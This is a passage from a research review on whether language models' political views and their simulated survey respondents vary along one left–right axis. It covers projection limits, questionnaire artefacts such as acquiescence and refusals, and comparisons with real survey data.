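The first axis accounts for 76.6% of the variance among simulated politicians, which puts the participation ratio between about 1.6 and 1.7 however the rest is distributed. This mostly reflects the gap between the parties, which, as in Congress, can hide many disagreements within each party. Because the politicians are simulated, the result doesn't show that the models' own preferences are nearly one-dimensional.

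### What borrowed axes leave out

Projection discards every preference that doesn't lie along the chosen axes. Suppose the only policies were a wealth tax, legal abortion and stricter animal welfare laws. Among the politicians, support for the first two rises and falls together by the same amount, and nobody cares about the third. The politicians then differ along a single axis, which weights the wealth tax and abortion equally and gives animal welfare no weight. A model's position on that axis is the sum of its utilities for the first two policies, divided by √2. The utilities in the table are differences from the politicians' average.

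| | Wealth tax | Legal abortion | Animal welfare | Position on axis | Share of squared utilities captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.8 | 100% |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2.8 | 24% |
| Model C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 50% |

All three models have the same position on the projection. It omits Model B's strongest preference and the difference between Model C's views on taxes and abortion. An analyst who saw only the positions would conclude that the models had identical politics. The last column shows the problem, so a projection should be reported with the share it captures for each model.

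The real map can miss far more. Thirty-eight politicians can differ from their average in at most 37 independent directions, whereas 136 policies allow well over a hundred. The simulated politicians therefore don't differ at all in nearly a hundred directions, and a map with two axes also omits most of the directions in which they do differ. The left–right scale from the Cooperative Election Study has the same limitation, because voters determine its axis.

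Grok 4.3's position of +3.0 could mean that it is mildly conservative on most policies, or that strong liberal and conservative preferences partly cancel out. A model whose preferences were unrelated to American party politics would also tend to land near the middle. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused to choose, and Phan and colleagues counted each refusal as an even split between the two policies, which could also move its position toward the middle. They left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because it almost always refused when the choice was close.

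Using simulated politicians makes the method partly circular, because the models' own choices are placed on axes that come from Llama's simulation of American politics. If Llama exaggerates how closely politicians follow their parties, the first axis will look more dominant than it should. The results show signs of this. Of the eleven politicians whose coordinates Phan and colleagues list, only Tulsi Gabbard falls between Biden and Romney on the first axis, and Romney and Trump are 0.2 apart despite their public disagreements on trade. Suchecki and Florès found a similar narrowing when models simulated ordinary Europeans.

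Llama may also have filled gaps in its knowledge of Democratic politicians with its own preferences. Models trained on similar text would then appear closer to Democrats than they are. Phan and colleagues add that the simulated positions may be out of date. Using politicians' real votes or survey answers would remove the circularity, but projection would still lose information.

### How much can a few dozen models show?

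A few dozen models are too few to measure precisely how strongly views on different issues are correlated. With 43 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.3 between views on health care and policing would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.55. The true correlation could be zero, or much stronger than is typical among American voters.

The real uncertainty is larger because models from the same developer share training data and methods. Suppose a study covers forty models, four from each of ten developers, and answers from the same developer's models correlate at 0.8 on each issue. When estimating the correlation between two issues, the forty models provide about as much information as 40 / (1 + 3 × 0.8²), or roughly 14, independent ones. The interval around 0.3 then runs from about −0.27 to 0.72. Even 14 may be too high, since different developers train on much of the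 same public text. Averaging each developer's models before comparing developers avoids counting near-copies as separate evidence, but leaves only ten data points.

A single unusual developer can also create an axis. If five models gave identical answers on migration and gender and Grok differed on both, the correlation between the two issues would be exactly 1 or −1, whatever the reason for each difference, and without Grok it would be undefined. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with each developer left out in turn. Conversely, when nearly all the models fall in one quadrant of a test and few are conservative, there is little variation to reveal a left–right axis.

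A few dozen models are enough to establish a common lean if it appears across many questions and developers. A sample of that size can also rule out the strictest version of the one-axis hypothesis, since a single model that is reliably liberal on health care and conservative on policing would be a counterexample. But we couldn't tell from that one model how strongly the two issues are connected in others.

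## Can a questionnaire create or hide an axis?

A questionnaire can make unrelated opinions look like a single axis or a single axis look like two. Recorded answers depend on the respondent's opinions, but also on habits such as agreeing with most statements, the wording of the instructions, and how the researcher scores a refusal. Anything that affects many items at once will produce correlations between them.

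### Two axes fixed in advance

Many studies of language models have used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each from −10 to +10.

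The scoring formula is secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website and fitting a linear formula to the scores. On 50 sets left out of the fit, the fitted formula's typical error was about 0.003 points.

| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that count | 18 | 43 |
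| Average change in score from one extreme answer to the other | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
| Variance of the score if all answers are random | 3.91 | 1.54 |
| Split of statements by the direction in which agreeing moves the score | 9 and 9 | 12 and 31 |

No statement counts towards both axes, and one, about monopolies, counts towards neither. Changing one economic answer moves the economic score more than twice as far as changing one social answer moves the social score.

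The test can report a position, but it can't show how many dimensions the answers have. It applies the same weights to everyone, so it would return two scores whether one ideology determined all 62 answers or every answer was independent of the rest. Researchers can correlate the two scores across many respondents, and a correlation near 1 would suggest a single axis. But they need the individual answers to detect a third dimension or to show that the statements on one axis don't belong together.

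The social statements may not all measure the same attitude. Debevc and colleagues told models to answer as left-wing authoritarians. Excluding the smallest model, an average of 74% of the economic answers were left-wing, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian (50% would be chance). The models almost never refused. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, which the test scores as libertarian, though a real authoritarian socialist might well give the same answer. The social axis therefore seems to mix support for state power with other attitudes, which would fit Sakhawat and colleagues' finding that it barely correlates with attitudes to authority. The models' training could also explain the result.

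A score near the centre is also hard to interpret, because it may not reflect moderate views. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to 0 on both axes, but its individual answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction exactly half the time, as they would if they didn't depend on the statements. Gemma 3 27B's answers pointed that way about 70% of the time.

### A habit of agreeing

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect in human surveys is around 10%.

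Suppose respondents rate their agreement with four left-wing statements, which call for higher taxes on the rich, legal abortion, smaller police budgets and more immigration. Their opinions on the four issues are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Some respondents also agree more readily than others, whatever their opinions. This tendency adds the same amount to all four of a person's answers and also has a variance of 1. Each answer then has a variance of 2, half of it shared with the other answers, so every pair of answers has a correlation of 0.5. The first principal component accounts for 62.5% of the variance, and all four statements load on it equally. It looks like a left–right axis, even though the respondents' opinions on the four issues are unrelated.

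Now suppose the researcher replaces two of the statements with right-wing ones that call for lower taxes on the rich and a ban on abortion, and reverses their scores so that a high number always means left. A person who agrees readily now looks further left on two issues and further right on the other two.

| | Four left-wing statements | Two left-wing, two right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between the six pairs | 0.5 for all six | 0.5 for two, −0.5 for four |
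| Share of variance in first component | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Participation ratio | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Share of variance in the average left–right score that comes from agreeing | 80% | 0% |

Reversed items remove the habit from the average score but leave it in the correlation matrix. The first component is just as large as before, but it now contrasts the left-wing statements with the right-wing ones, so a researcher who looks at the weights can see that it isn't a left–right axis. The participation ratio ignores signs, so researchers can't use it to detect the problem.

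The same habit can hide a real axis. Suppose the respondents in the second version also differ along a left–right axis with a variance of 1. Two statements that lean the same way now correlate at 0.67. For a left-wing and a right-wing statement, the effects of the axis and the habit cancel, so the correlation is 0. The data therefore appear to have two unrelated dimensions, one for each type of statement. Including both a left-wing and a right-wing statement on every issue solves the problem, because subtracting one answer from the other cancels the habit and adding them measures it.

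The Political Compass balances its economic statements but not its social ones. Debevc and colleagues calculate that giving the same extreme answer to everything leaves the economic score at 0 and moves the social score by 4.36 points. They describe the result of always strongly disagreeing as authoritarian, but they have probably reversed the direction. When they told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", all 12 model versions moved in the authoritarian direction, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Statements about racial superiority, the advantages of a one-party state and astrology had some of the largest increases in agreement. Astrology has little to do with the other two, so the instruction probably made the models agree more in general.

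Language models differ in whether they lean towards "yes" or "no". In tests with 37,975 question variations, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found a lean towards "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". *Plausible but Not Valid* compared people with 37 models role-playing them, using statements worded in both directions. The average model agreed slightly more than people did, by 0.24 human standard deviations, but individual models ranged from −0.54 to +1.26.

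For a study that compares models, this spread matters more than the average, because a habit that all models share equally would not change the correlations. A mix of models that tend to say yes and models that tend to say no would produce the false axis in the four-item example.

### Refusals

Suppose four models are equally left-wing whenever they answer, scoring 1 on every issue. They refuse 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the questions, and the researcher scores each refusal as a neutral 0. With enough questions on each issue, the models' average scores will be about 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on every issue. The scores on any two issues will have a correlation close to 1, and the models will seem to lie along a left–right axis even though they differ only in how often they refuse.

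Refusals had a similar effect on a large test of models' values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) examined a test with 43,960 user requests that each involve an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness or intellectual property rights. An AI judge compares each response with graded examples to see which value it favours, and the results are used to rank the values for each model. For some values, the strongest examples were often refusals, so a model that refuses a lot will rank all of those values highly. For many of the 12 models in the original test, how highly a model ranked a value was strongly correlated with how often that value's strongest examples were refusals. The correlation was positive for Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

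The researchers then built a new version, with requests designed so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse them and graded examples that contained no refusals. The models' rankings still correlated somewhat with the original refusal measure. Other models might have refused requests that Claude accepted, but there is probably also a real dimension of caution, meaning that a model that favours one safety-related value tends to favour others.

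Refusals can also make one change during training look like many. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied Olmo 3 7B, whose training data is public. They used the data from one training stage to predict which values would rise and which would fall, with a rank correlation of 0.74. According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, most of the change was a drop in how often Olmo refused.

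### Random answers and changes of wording

A model's score can vary because the model answers the same prompt differently each time, or because the prompt changes. Debevc and colleagues call these response entropy and prompt sensitivity, and separate them with the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance between the prompts' average scores

For example, suppose a model's score is equally likely to be 0 or 2 with one prompt, and 2 or 4 with another. The variance within each prompt is 1. The two averages, 1 and 3, also have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2.

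To measure both parts, Debevc and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. They did this for 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer order and other features. Changing the questionnaire's language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

Setting the sampling temperature to zero makes a model always choose its most probable answer, which removes response entropy. But in the larger models the total variation stayed roughly the same, because prompt sensitivity rose. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of agreeing with one wording of a question and a 45% chance with another. At normal temperature its average answer differs little between the two, but at zero it always agrees with the first and always disagrees with the second. Getting the same answer twenty times at a low temperature is therefore weak evidence of a stable opinion.

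Response entropy raises the participation ratio, a measure of the number of dimensions, as careless answers do in a survey of people, but prompt sensitivity can lower it. If each row of the data comes from a different wording, and some wordings make the model agree more with everything, the items will be correlated across rows even though only the wording has changed. Averaging each model's answers over many wordings before correlating the items avoids most of this problem.

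### How steady are the answers?

Answers to the Political Compass can change with the prompt because the model is playing a character, as well as because its answers are unstable. Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, gathered 156,240 answers from six models using 420 prompt variants, which combined 20 instructions with 21 descriptions of a person, such as "far right" or "lower class". Describing the person's politics changed the scores substantially in almost all cases. Gender and class usually had an effect, while age and nationality had no statistically significant effect. Much of this change comes from the model playing the character it was given. A principal component analysis with the 420 variants as rows would largely recover the characters the researchers chose.

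Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, looked at 2,693 tests completed by four small models and by versions of each that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on eight datasets. Despite the title, they analysed what influences the scores, not how the items correlate. The wording of the prompt and the fine-tuning affected the scores, but settings such as temperature hardly did.

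Training on neutral data changed the scores about as often as training on political data. For example, Llama 3's economic score changed significantly after training on three of the four neutral datasets and two of the four political ones. With so few datasets, a small difference between the two types could go unnoticed. But neutral text seems unlikely to change a model's politics. Fine-tuning might instead have changed how readily the models agree, which would change their answers to many items at once. Kamal and colleagues did not test this.

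Newer models often answer repeated questions more consistently than people do. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) had nine models answer in the role of real survey participants and compared their answers with the participants' own.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when a question is repeated | 73% | 54–99% (seven of nine above people) |
| Same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | 85% | 90% for one model, 100% for eight |
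| Same side taken on two opposite statements | 8% | 21% for Llama 4 Scout, 24% for Qwen |

Llama 4 Scout gave the same answer to a repeated question 93% of the time, yet it often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, or rejected both. A model can therefore give very repeatable answers without expressing a consistent opinion, as it would if it steadily agreed with whatever statement it was given (acquiescence).

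*Plausible but Not Valid* found that 23 of 31 models gave answers at least as repeatable as a published human benchmark. But switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, about five times as much as repeating it in the same language. Splitting the questionnaire into 12 separate requests also changed the answers, sometimes by more than a standard deviation. A model that answers everything in one request can match later answers to earlier ones, which might create correlations that would not appear if it answered each question separately.

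High repeatability also complicates comparisons with people. Suppose the true correlations among fifteen items are 0.4 for both people and models, but 70% of the variation in people's answers is stable, compared with 95% for models. The observed correlations will be 0.28 for people and 0.38 for models, and the participation ratios will be 7.2 for people and 5.0 for models. The models will look more one-dimensional even though the underlying structure is identical. A fair comparison requires correcting both sets of correlations for random error.

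### Forced choice and free text

Most early studies with the Political Compass told models that they had to pick one of the four answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten models without that instruction, and even the most compliant model failed to choose an option about a quarter of the time. Three of the four GPT models never chose one. In a sample of 100 responses that didn't choose an option, the model emphasised that it couldn't express an opinion in 95% and gave arguments for both sides in 63%.

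They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model switched in the other direction. Random error would have produced changes both ways, so the models must have agreed too readily in multiple choice, disagreed too readily in free text, or both. Most of the switches moved the economic score to the right and the social score in the libertarian direction, so the format alone changed the models' apparent politics on both axes.

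Free text also has artefacts. Röttger and colleagues still demanded a clear stance and relied on another model to classify the texts. But free text can reveal similarities that an agree–disagree scale hides. Wright and colleagues found that models playing left-wing and right-wing characters gave very different multiple-choice answers, but their written explanations shared many arguments. On social values, 32 recurring arguments appeared for every political orientation, including that marijuana is less harmful than some legal substances.

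Newer models answer more consistently when only the wording changes. Röttger and colleagues tried ten near-identical versions of the multiple-choice question, and GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Eight of the nine newer models that Chidichimo and colleagues tested gave the same answer to every paraphrase. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two studies used different questions and the newer models were playing characters.

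Scores still differ between formats. Debevc and colleagues had Qwen 3 models write an answer before choosing an option, with and without the models' "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length first. Thinking typically reduced the area of the compass over which a model's scores were scattered by about half, but it moved the average economic score 0.33 points to the left. Compared with choosing an option directly, thinking first moved the scores 1.9 points to the left and 1.5 points in the libertarian direction, although that comparison used only 12 prompts per model. If a study finds a single axis in multiple-choice answers, repeating the analysis on free text would show whether the axis depends on the format.

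## Are people simulated by a model more one-dimensional than real people?

Simulated respondents' opinions are usually more strongly correlated with one another than those of the people they imitate, but only some come close to varying along a single axis. In two studies from November 2026, models playing Americans mostly answered according to the party named in their profile, while models playing Europeans gave answers with about five effective dimensions, compared with nearly ten for real Europeans.

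### Simulated Americans and the party line

Bang and colleagues gave models profiles of real participants in three American surveys and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. Each profile stated the participant's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The first survey, of 622 people recruited online, had 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The second was the national 2024 General Social Survey, with 12 questions on subjects from redistribution to abortion. The third asked 1,284 people about federal spending in five areas.

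Each figure in the table is the value for simulated people divided by the value for real people, so 1 means the two are equal. The first column of figures gives this ratio for the average absolute correlation between questions on different issues, such as climate and veterans' care.

| Model | Survey | Correlation between issues | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Variance explained by party |
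|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Online | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Federal spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Online | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma-4-26B | General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Federal spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Online | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |
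| Second sample of people | All three | 0.98–1.08 | 0.98–1.09 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.01–1.20 |

The last row is what Bang and colleagues call the human floor. Two random samples of people differ slightly by chance, so even a perfect simulation would not score exactly 1. Every simulated figure is well outside the range expected from chance.

If party were the only link between two issues, tripling the share of the variance that party explains would triple the correlation between them. Real opinions have other links too, which helps explain why, in six of the seven simulations, the correlation between issues rose by a smaller factor than party's share of the variance. Correlations between questions on the same issue, which were already high among real people, rose by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.4.

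GPT-6.1-Sol is the most extreme on every measure, but it gave all of a person's answers in one call. For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers read the answer probabilities separately for each question. This difference may explain part of GPT's result.

Ratios don't show how close the simulated public is to a single axis, but a control condition allows a rough estimate. In it, Bang and colleagues drew each answer at random from the real distribution for that question, ignoring the person's other answers. This makes the true correlations zero, but in samples of about 155 people, chance produces an average absolute correlation of about 0.064. That was 0.37 times the average for real people in the online survey, so the average for real people is about 0.17. Multiplying this by the ratios in the table gives the other rows below.

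| Online survey, 14 questions | Average correlation between issues | Approximate upper limit on participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.17 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.30 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.49 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.81 | 1.5 |

The participation ratios are upper limits because answers to questions on the same issue correlate more strongly than answers to questions on different issues. GPT's simulated Americans were therefore close to one-dimensional on these questions, whereas Qwen's probably had several dimensions.

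### Why randomness doesn't fix it

Making a model answer more randomly lowers the correlations without making its simulated people more realistic. Bang and colleagues tried raising the sampling temperature, adding an invented life story to each profile, and telling the model that real people often hold mixed views. They then adjusted the answers so that the totals for each question matched the real totals within each party. This calibration removes the exaggerated gap between the parties but cannot add the missing differences of opinion within each party.

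The table shows Qwen's results on the online survey, again relative to real people. Reliability is the correlation between a simulated person's answers when the model gets the same question twice. For real people, it is the correlation between their answers in two interviews ten days apart.

| Version | Reliability | Correlation between issues | Correlation once answers are consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
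| Profile only | 0.52 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| Told that people hold mixed views | 0.44 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| Life story added | 0.43 | 1.02 | 1.65 |
| Higher temperature | 0.34 | 0.86 | 1.66 |

Simulated people given a life story answer so inconsistently that random error hides much of the connection between their opinions, so the correlation looks almost exactly human. Dividing each correlation ratio by the reliability ratio roughly corrects for this error. With a higher temperature, the result is about 2.5 (0.86 / 0.34), so the underlying opinions are still far more closely connected than real people's.

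The last column shows a direct test of this. The researchers "sharpened" the model's answers by raising the probability of each option to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Squaring the probabilities, for example, turns a 60–40 split into 69–31. They used a power of 20, which makes the model almost always choose its most likely answer. (Sharpening undoes a change of temperature, so the first and last rows are the same.) Once the simulated people were about as consistent as real ones, the excess correlation returned.

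Inconsistent answers would also mislead anyone using a model to study how opinions change. Real people switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases over ten days. Qwen's simulated people did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, depending on the version, with nothing to prompt the change.

Gemma's answers were already about as consistent as people's, and raising the temperature barely changed them. After calibration, the correlation between issues in its answers was 2.03 times the human figure, and the higher temperature reduced that only to 1.92 times. Calibration had corrected the gap between the parties, so much of the excess correlation must come from differences within each party. One likely source is the ideology stated in the profile, which separates liberal Democrats from moderate ones.

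### Stable disagreements with one's own party

Giving each simulated person lasting disagreements with their party works better. Bang and colleagues randomly assigned each person a level of interest in politics, priorities among six broad values, and a position on each issue relative to people with similar politics, without using the real person's answers. One strong Democrat, for example, became somewhat more conservative than other Democrats on climate and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. People with a low interest in politics had many such deviations and those with a high interest had none, following Converse's finding that ideological consistency is found mostly among politically engaged people.

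With these additions and some sharpening, Qwen's simulated people were 0.95 times as reliable as real people, and their opinions on different issues were 1.10 times as correlated (the human floor was 1.06). The pattern of correlations was still less accurate than a second sample of people would be. Each of the 91 correlations between the 14 questions was off by about 0.18, compared with 0.12 for the second sample and 0.23 to 0.27 for the other versions after sharpening.

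The disagreements accounted for most of the improvement. Without them, the correlation between issues rose to 1.44 times the human figure. Replacing all the additions with irrelevant details about hobbies and daily routines raised it to 1.52 times, so the prompt's length did not explain the improvement. Giving each person a single ideology score also failed to match the real correlations at a realistic level of consistency.

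However, the model did not extend this variety to issues that the prompt left out. When the researchers stated positions on only three of the five issues, opinions on the other two remained about as closely tied to the rest as before (1.53 times the human figure, compared with 1.55). GPT-6.1-Sol, by contrast, applied each stated disagreement to every question on that issue, which made correlations within an issue about twice as high as people's. The method therefore adds dimensions that the researchers have written into the profile, but it doesn't show that the model can predict which opinions a person would hold independently of the others.

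Even a simulation with realistic correlations can miss many kinds of people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compares complete sets of 100 answers from two American surveys. It divides the distance from real people to the most similar simulated person by their distance to the most similar other real person. The ratio is calculated at the 95th percentile of distance, to focus on the people the simulation matches worst. A ratio of 1 means the simulation covers people as well as another real sample would.

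| | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn independently from real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model of real correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |

In the main tests, drawing each answer independently, which ignores every connection between questions, covered real people better than any of the six models did. Both this method and the other statistical method had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the real answers. Stronger models or different settings sometimes beat the independent draws. The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B's simulated people clustered around typical respondents. On the election survey, some of Qwen3.5-9B's simulated people had combinations of answers unusually far from those of any real participant.

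### Five dimensions in Europe

Suchecki and Florès used much longer profiles that did not mention party or ideology. Each of their 14,000 simulated Europeans had 31 attributes from a real participant in the European Social Survey: a country, nine facts about their circumstances, and 21 answers about personal values, such as how much they cared about following rules or being rich. The 15 test questions covered trust, politics, immigration, redistribution, authority, climate, religion and life satisfaction.

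The participation ratio was 9.67 for the real Europeans, 5.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès calculated it from the correlation matrix of the 15 questions, using the 12,442 people with complete answers from all three sources. This means that the formula for correlation matrices can be turned around to find the typical correlation:

mean squared correlation = (15 / PR − 1) / 14

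| | Participation ratio | Typical correlation | Possible share of variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 9.67 | 0.20 | 10–25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.03 | 0.38 | 20–42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.31 | 0.36 | 19–40% |

The typical correlation is the square root of the mean squared correlation. The last column gives the lowest and highest shares of the variation that the first component could account for, given each participation ratio. Even at the top of the range, most of the variation in the simulated answers lies outside the first component. The models roughly halved the number of dimensions but did not reduce it to one.

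Random error in people's answers accounts for some of the difference. Suchecki and Florès treat measurement error as separate from dimensionality, but error raises the participation ratio. When they asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times, its average reliability was 0.825. If people's reliability is 0.7, correcting both sets of correlations for error gives about 7.1 dimensions for people and 4.1 for GPT-5-mini. Error would explain the whole gap only if people's reliability were about 0.45.

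### Following the closest cue

The 31 attributes in the profiles predicted 70% of the variance in Gemini's simulated answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, but only 19% in real people's answers. The simulated answers also correlated more strongly with the answer a typical person with that profile would give (0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini) than with the actual person's answer (0.28 and 0.26).

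Suchecki and Florès used a Shapley decomposition to find out which attributes mattered. This method adds the attributes to a prediction one at a time, in many orders, and averages how much each one improves the prediction. Suppose age alone predicts 30% of the variance in an answer, education alone predicts 20%, and both together predict 40%. Age adds 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 25 points. Education adds 20 or 10, so its share is 15. The shares add up to 40 even though the two attributes predict some of the same variance.

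| Share of predictable variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Circumstances, such as age and income | 31% | 33% | 21% |
| Personal values | 37% | 53% | 70% |

The models relied especially on whichever value was closest in meaning to the question. On support for reducing income differences, the profile's statement about equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 48% in Gemini's, but only 14% in people's. Country was the best predictor of real people's answers. Caring for nature was the main influence on the models' answers about personal responsibility for climate change. When no value closely matched the question, as with confidence in taking part in politics, education mattered most.

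The models' answers depended on at least as many attributes as people's did. For a typical question, the predictable variance was spread as if seven or eight attributes mattered equally for the models, and six for people. But the same attributes affected many questions, which makes the answers vary together. "Understanding different people" was among the three strongest predictors of GPT-5-mini's answers to eight of the 15 questions, including trust, immigration and worry about climate change.

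Relying on the closest cue also means that answers to some questions depend on different cues. GPT-5-mini's answers about obedience depended mostly on the value placed on following rules, while its answers about life satisfaction depended on income and health. This could be why five dimensions remained.

An experiment confirmed that GPT-5-mini was using these cues. For each question, the researchers removed the three strongest predictors from 1,000 profiles. The profiles then explained about half as much of the variation in answers, and the remaining attributes made up for less than a fifth of the loss. Removing the predictors changed 53% of the answers, compared with about 30% when the model answered the same prompt again. With less information, the model also gave the most common answer more often (55% of responses, up from 45%), whereas real people with the same partial profile would still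 differ from one another.

The profiles always listed values immediately before the question, which might have made the models rely on them more. Florès founded a company that sells simulated survey samples, although most of these findings are evidence against using such samples to represent individuals.

### Specialist stereotypes among philosophers

Models also rely on obvious cues when they simulate experts. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) had seven models answer 100 philosophical questions as 277 real philosophers, using profiles that included their specialities and where they studied. In GPT-5.1's answers, specialising in the philosophy of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with holding a biological view of personal identity. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, that correlation was not significant, and no correlation between a background characteristic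 and a philosophical position exceeded 0.29.

Some of the stereotypes exaggerated real differences. Specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but the difference averaged 69 points across the models. The models correctly predicted that philosophers of religion are much more likely than others to believe in God.

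Answers to each question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much among real philosophers as among simulated ones. The six largest principal components accounted for 28% to 34% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 22% in people's. This difference in variance explained is weaker evidence of lost dimensions than it appears, because the real philosophers answered only 19% of the questions. If skipping one question was unrelated to skipping another, only about ten people would have answered both questions in a typical pair, far too few to measure a correlation well.

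Shi and Haupt also trained a small Llama model on real philosophers' answers. The overall strength of the correlations between its answers became more realistic, but the model then gave the same answer for every philosopher on 15 questions. Making the correlations more realistic therefore doesn't necessarily restore the variety of answers to each question.

### Does the profile supply the axis?

The American profiles stated a party and an ideology, and the answers lined up with party. The European profiles listed values, and the answers had about five dimensions. The two studies also used different models, countries and questions. All the American questions concerned politics or society, while some of the European ones, such as those about life satisfaction, have little to do with left and right. Comparing the studies therefore cannot establish that a model produces a left–right axis only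 when its instructions contain one.

A profile can make simulated people's opinions more closely correlated than real people's without naming a party. The typical correlation among simulated Europeans was 1.8 to 1.9 times the human figure, about the same as Qwen's 1.73 in the American online survey.

Better evidence comes from a version of the American experiment that left out the profile. Bang and colleagues had each model invent 400 life stories and matched them to the survey's participants by their likely characteristics. The model then answered from the story alone, without a direct statement of party or ideology. They compared this with adding a story to the usual profile. They calibrated the overall totals in both versions to the real ones, but not the totals within each party.

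| Correlation between issues, relative to people (online survey) | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| Profile and life story | 1.25 | 2.44 |
| Life story only | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Without the profile, the opinions went from more connected than real people's to less connected. Chance alone would produce a figure of 0.37, so little structure remained. The simulated people's answers were also inconsistent, just over half as reliable as real people's, but correcting for that would raise the correlations only to about the human level. The comparison is especially clear for Gemma, where adding a story to the profile changed almost nothing but removing the profile cut the correlation by three-quarters. The stories also differed from the profiles in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of naming a party.

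Profiles with little information about a person's opinions can also produce simulated answers that are too weakly related. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) gave models people's backgrounds and sampled their answers one question at a time. They measured coherence with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 1 when answers to related questions rise and fall together and near 0 when they are unrelated. On questions about teachers' confidence in their abilities, untrained models missed the human value by about 0.8 on average. Since the questions were designed to measure related abilities, an error that large almost certainly means the simulated answers were barely related.

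Training on one question at a time made the totals for each question more accurate but removed little of this error. Huang and colleagues then trained a model on complete questionnaires and combined it with the one trained on single questions. On a set of questions about personal values, in countries absent from the training data, this reduced Qwen3.5-9B's average error in alpha from 0.49 to 0.03. Excessive consistency is therefore not inevitable. When a model answers each question separately, only the profile can link the answers. They will correlate too strongly if the model follows the profile too rigidly, and too weakly if the profile contains little relevant to the questions.

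The simplest way to test whether the left–right axis comes from the profile would be to have one model simulate the same people answering the same questions, with and without party and ideology in their profiles, keeping everything else fixed. Comparing how much variance the first component explains, and which questions contribute to it, would show whether including them creates the axis or strengthens one that was already there.

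### A picture of other people

These results don't measure a model's own values. When GPT-6.1-Sol plays a strong Democrat and then a strong Republican, it gives opposite answers about taxes, which cannot both be its own view. A political scientist with no party loyalty could fill in the same questionnaires and exaggerate the differences in the same way.

The models' default answers do not have the same rigid structure. In the comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues, for example, Mistral Large was liberal on health care and immigration but conservative on policing. A model can therefore exaggerate partisans' views when simulating them and still give a mix of liberal and conservative answers by default.

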